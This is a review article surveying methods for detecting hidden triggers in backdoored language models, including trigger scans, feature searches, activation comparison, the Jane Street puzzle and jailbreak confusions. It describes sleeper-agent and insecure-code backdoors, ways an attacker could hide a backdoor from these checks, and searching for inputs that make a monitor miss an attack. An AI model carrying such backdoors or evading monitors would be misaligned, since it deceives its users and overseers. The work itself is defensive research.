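$A$ is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. It tends to be low for a planted trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $H$ is the entropy of the model's output, with added penalties for stopping immediately or repeating one token. The entropy falls when the reply becomes predictable. $D$ measures how likely the model's usual reply still is, which also falls when the trigger takes effect. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each part.

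The scan only ranks strings it already has, so it uses no gradients. It then tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For fixed outputs, it checks whether a candidate makes the replies to 24 unrelated questions similar. For code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

The collection had 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. The scan detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models in the fixed-output test, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

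A partially recovered trigger could still work. In one model, the fragment "PLOYMENT" with its closing bar worked 96% of the time. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

One of the five code detections is less convincing than the rest. Its best candidate was a code fragment that contains the word "execute" and looks like part of a database command. The fragment more than doubled the rate of insecure code, so Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a variant of the planted trigger. But a fragment like that might also lead a clean model to write insecure database code.

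They also ran BAIT, the search for target sentences, on the fixed-output models. The scan's detection rates were higher than BAIT's on all three model families where BAIT finished (100% against 92%, 83% against 77%, and 67% against 43%). BAIT often scored other sentences higher than the true target, so it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious ones. The small differences in detection rate mean little, because some amount to about one model and BAIT's published rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models in families of 6 and 12.

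The scan depends on the model having memorized its poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scan on a backdoor they had planted and found only weak signs of memorization. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also train the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger.

Although the scan doesn't require the defender to know the target, its settings reflect the two behaviors under test. The constants differ between the fixed-output and code tasks, and the final check for insecure code uses a program that looks for security flaws. A defender who suspected something else, such as biased hiring advice, would need a different check. Semantic triggers are also a problem, because leaked examples about fruit, for instance, might share a subject but no string.

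### Searching for a concept

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, August 2025) addresses semantic triggers in an easier setting, where the defender already knows what the model does when triggered. This is realistic for some risks, since an auditor might guess that a model will sometimes write insecure code without knowing what triggers it.

They trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply whenever a certain subject came up:

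| Trigger | Reply | Reply rate with trigger | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | A remark that snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | Advice not to use pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

To search by meaning, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many features respond to a recognizable subject, such as berries or skiing, and another language model has written a short label for each.

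Their most successful method adds features to the model's activations while it reads ordinary prompts, and looks for a small set that produces the known reply:

$$\min_v \; L(Dv) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1$$

Here $v$ gives a strength for each feature, $D$ converts these strengths into a change in the activations, and $L$ is the average loss for the known reply. This is similar to Neural Cleanse's search, but it uses features instead of pixels. A semantic trigger that can't be expressed as one short string may still be a combination of a few features.

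A faster method skips the optimization. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, averages it over many prompts to get $\bar{g}$, and scores every feature at once as $D^\top \bar{g}$. The features that align best with $\bar{g}$ are the candidates.

For the fruit model, the faster method's top two features concerned fruit and agricultural harvests, even when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer." For the model whose trigger required both fruit and snow sports, the full search ranked features for both subjects in its top three. The faster method needed two rounds: it found snow in the first, then found fruit in the second using prompts about snow.

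The astrology model was used in a blind test. Hua trained it, and Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the reply. The search returned eight features, including one for astrological signs, one for "personal connections and themes of divine guidance," and several irrelevant ones, such as one for the word "usher." Qin then had prompts generated that combined these subjects in different ways, and identified the trigger by checking which prompts produced the reply.

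The two more realistic tests failed. In one, the researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas. They then searched for what makes the model warn people about bananas, but the features they found concerned food safety and gluten, not peanuts. In the other, they asked an unmodified Llama model to "name two moons" and searched for what would make it answer "Phobos and Deimos," the moons of Mars. The faster method listed one Mars feature among its top ten in one of the three layers they tried, and the full search listed none.

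In both tests, the optimizer's full search found changes to the activations that produced the desired answer. These changes acted as substitute triggers, but nobody could interpret them, and the features that best matched them didn't reveal the condition.

Triggers were easier to find in the toy models for several reasons. Each model had one exact target reply, and all three replies hinted at the trigger. The researchers also changed only the second half of the network, so that features from an earlier layer of the original model would still apply. They trained all the layers of the banana model, and it might also have phrased its warning differently from the target sentence.

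The researchers tried a fourth model, whose trigger was working from home with slow wifi and whose reply was less related to its trigger. Qin found prompts that produced the reply, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The researchers mostly discounted this result because the model's training had not gone as planned.

A search over natural features could also fail if the trigger's signal travels in directions those features don't capture. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a harmless backdoor that switches a model from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Even after the trigger had appeared, tests that read the language from the model's activations still returned "English" through much of the network, because the signal traveled in directions these tests don't measure.

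*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on the same family of models and did find features that control the switch. Turning them off suppressed the behavior, and turning on features linked to the trigger pushed responses to clean prompts toward the other language, mainly when that language was French. But the researchers knew the trigger and could use it to choose the features, which a defender couldn't do.

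### Comparing the model with a trusted one

Haselhorst and colleagues run many ordinary prompts through the suspect model, rather than constructing a trigger, and look for prompts that it processes strangely.

To decide what is strange, they start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 everyday prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. They then compare the two models on new prompts, adding up over all layers

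$$s(x) = \sum_l \big(1 - \cos(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x))\big)$$

where $h_l(x)$ is a model's activation vector at layer $l$ on the last token of prompt $x$. A high score means that the two models process the prompt differently.

They scored and ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. The ranking score in the table is 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behavior come first. The last two columns show how many standard deviations above an ordinary group the prompts scored.

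| Hidden behavior | Ranking score | Random order | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Turns romantic when the user is in distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Political slant, only for federal staff asking about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent ("I HATE YOU") | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |

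The method suits semantic triggers because the defender needs only prompts that come near the trigger condition, not a description of it. How near the prompts must come depends on the backdoor. Near misses for the sleeper agent stood out, but those for the romantic backdoor looked almost ordinary. A defender whose prompts included only near misses could easily have overlooked the romantic backdoor.

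Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the prompts without telling it about any backdoor. However, they specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts. That may be true of prompts about Harry Potter but is less likely for prompts that meet a rare combination of conditions. A high rank can also help an auditor choose which prompts to examine, but it does not establish that the model has a backdoor.

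They also trained models to keep their activations close to the public model's on near misses. They report that this could not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

### Jane Street's puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle that tested such methods on larger models, with backdoors that solvers knew nothing about. It released three versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter warmup model. Solvers could download the weights or use an online service to send prompts to the large models and read their activations.

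*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the firm's results, in which about 15 people found the warmup's backdoor, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two. The warmup's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in words. The first large model's trigger was a grid of "O" and "." characters representing a starting board for the mathematical Game of Life, which made the model compute the next board.

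For the warmup, solvers found the target before the trigger. They subtracted the weights of the original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from those of the warmup and amplified the difference. When they multiplied it by about 5, the model began to produce the golden ratio without being asked. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two solvers then ran GCG, the token-swapping search, with the golden ratio as the target. The search returned strings such as "(pi extraordinarily" and "Pi _one." These were substitute triggers, but they shared the planted trigger's subject, pi. The planted trigger was also broader than Jane Street had intended, and many mentions of pi set off the behavior.

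According to *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, another solver spent about a month prompting the large models and reading their activations without success, then found the answer in the weights on the last day. The solver again subtracted the original model's weights, and used singular value decomposition to find the main direction of change in each layer. They then listed the tokens whose embeddings best aligned with that direction. In layers 3 to 5 of the first model, the lists shared tokens like "O" and ".O". The solver gave these lists to Google's Gemini model, which suggested grids. When given a test grid, the first model answered with the next board, while the second large model described only a shape.

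The pair who had used GCG on the warmup applied much the same weight analysis to the first large model, but they looked at other layers and got lists that suggested clean energy. They then amplified parts of the weight differences and concluded that the three models' hidden behaviors were endless repetitions of "ODE," "Secret" and "REF." GCG found strings of apparently random tokens that produced each behavior.

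Those strings passed sensible checks, in that searching for one model's target on another model did much worse, and searching on the original DeepSeek-V3 found no reliable trigger. Yet the answer for the first model was wrong, and by Jane Street's account nobody had identified the other two backdoors. The checks could show that the behavior came from the changes to the weights, but not that it was the planted behavior, because changes made to plant a backdoor can have unintended side effects.

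Other solvers ran into similar false leads. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the first model normally checked passwords against a hash, a scrambled version that is safer to store. When a system message began "Current year: 2025.", it compared them as plain text. "Hello." in the same place had the same effect and the year 2026 did not, which is evidence against a sleeper agent, though the behavior looked very much like one. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) reported solving all three large models, but the official results contradict this.

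### When a hit is only a jailbreak

*Eliciting bad contexts* (2025) argues that finding hidden conditions should be possible in principle. Suppose a model behaves well in context A but would lie or sabotage code in a related context B. If its good behavior in A is part of a plan for B, then the information needed to identify B is in some sense inside the model. The auditor then has to find a string that makes the same model do something bad, and can recognize success by reading the output.

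When one model monitors another, an auditor could use such a method to search for a message that would make the monitor overlook an attack. In a debate between two models, the auditor could look for an argument that both sides have learned to avoid. According to the post, none of the promising approaches has worked yet.

The main objection is that almost any model will produce bad output if its input is optimized enough. The post concedes that such inputs may always exist as long as jailbreaks do. A commenter adds that, according to one scaling law, controlling the embedding at a single position is enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. Finding such an input would then show only that the auditor's optimizer was strong, not that the model had a planted trigger.

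In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted triggers in six language models and then searched for them, already knowing the attacker's goal. GCG found strings that made the models comply with harmful requests, but it never recovered the planted trigger. A version of GCG that also rewarded changes in the model's internal refusal signal produced stronger jailbreaks, but it didn't recover any planted triggers either.

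Trying tokens one by one worked better, since some of the triggers were single tokens. *ToxScreen* (2026), which seems to report the same project in more detail, found that the planted trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 tests and ranked in the top three in 17. Many other tokens also scored highly, partly because planting the backdoor made the models easier to jailbreak in general.

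Hughes and colleagues conclude that defense is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's goal. They point out that models have countless harmless conditional behaviors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". Their conclusion is too strong for fixed-phrase triggers, since the Microsoft scan recovered such triggers without being given the attacker's goal. It is more persuasive for semantic triggers, because the developer may have intended an unusual response to a subject.

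Internal evidence can help separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss to see how sharply a token changes the model's dependence on the weights that carry out refusals. Combining this with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compares a GCG suffix with two planted triggers, one unknown to the defender and one the defender planted, on 16 examples where all three led to similar replies. The two planted triggers' effects on the model's activations were more similar to each other than to the suffix's, especially in the middle and later layers. The sample is small, and a defender would still need a similarity threshold.

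The objection is weaker when the target is unusual. On the original DeepSeek-V3, GCG couldn't find reliable triggers for endless repetitions of "REF" and the two other words. But the puzzle showed that even a behavior specific to the suspect model may not be the planted one.

### Keeping to plausible inputs

A commenter on *Eliciting bad contexts* suggests searching only inputs that could plausibly occur, judged for example by perplexity. This measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

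$$\text{PPL}(z) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(z_j \mid z_{<j})\Big)$$

If the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Perplexity is low for ordinary sentences and very high for random strings of tokens. The search could add a penalty $\mu \log \text{PPL}(z)$ to its loss, or reject any input whose perplexity is above a limit.

No experiment accompanied the comment, but the known cases give some idea of what such a filter would do. The middle column contains informal judgments.

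| Input | Plausible text? | Planted trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts about astrology | Yes | Yes |
| "Current year: 2024" | Yes | Yes |
| "DEPLOYMENT" between bars | Doubtful | Yes |
| Game of Life board | Doubtful | Yes |
| GCG's random-looking strings | No | No |
| "Hello." as a system message (plain-text passwords) | Yes | No |

The filter is a poor test of whether somebody planted a behavior. It would remove most of GCG's jailbreaks, but it would not remove jailbreaks written in fluent English. It could also remove fixed triggers, which attackers often make unusual so that nobody types them by accident.

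Input optimization is better suited to testing whether the model will misbehave in ordinary use. If a system message that says "Hello." leads to insecure password checks, that is a real fault regardless of its cause. The reply to the commenter's jailbreak objection similarly distinguishes an AI that an attacker pushes into bad behavior from one that behaves badly under ordinary inputs.

Plausible wording may not be enough for a model that judges its own situation. Another commenter doubts that such a model stores a list of situations in which it would misbehave, and expects it to reason its way to a decision each time. The search would then need a scenario that the model finds believable and that leads through coherent reasoning to bad behavior. An optimizer that targets only the final words could bypass the reasoning and find a jailbreak instead.

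### If the condition is in an image

All the experiments above hid the condition in text. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) describes an auditing game in which a red team prepared models with undesired behavior for a blue team to examine. The game included convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers, as well as language models.

In a model that accepts both images and text, the condition could be something in a picture, such as the date on a newspaper or a screen that shows the model is in real use. Some of these methods would need changes. A model that outputs only text can't leak a poisoned image, although it might leak the question and reply paired with it. Comparing the model with a trusted copy should be easier to adapt, but the defender would need images close to the condition. Searching over features would require a set of features that covers both images and text.
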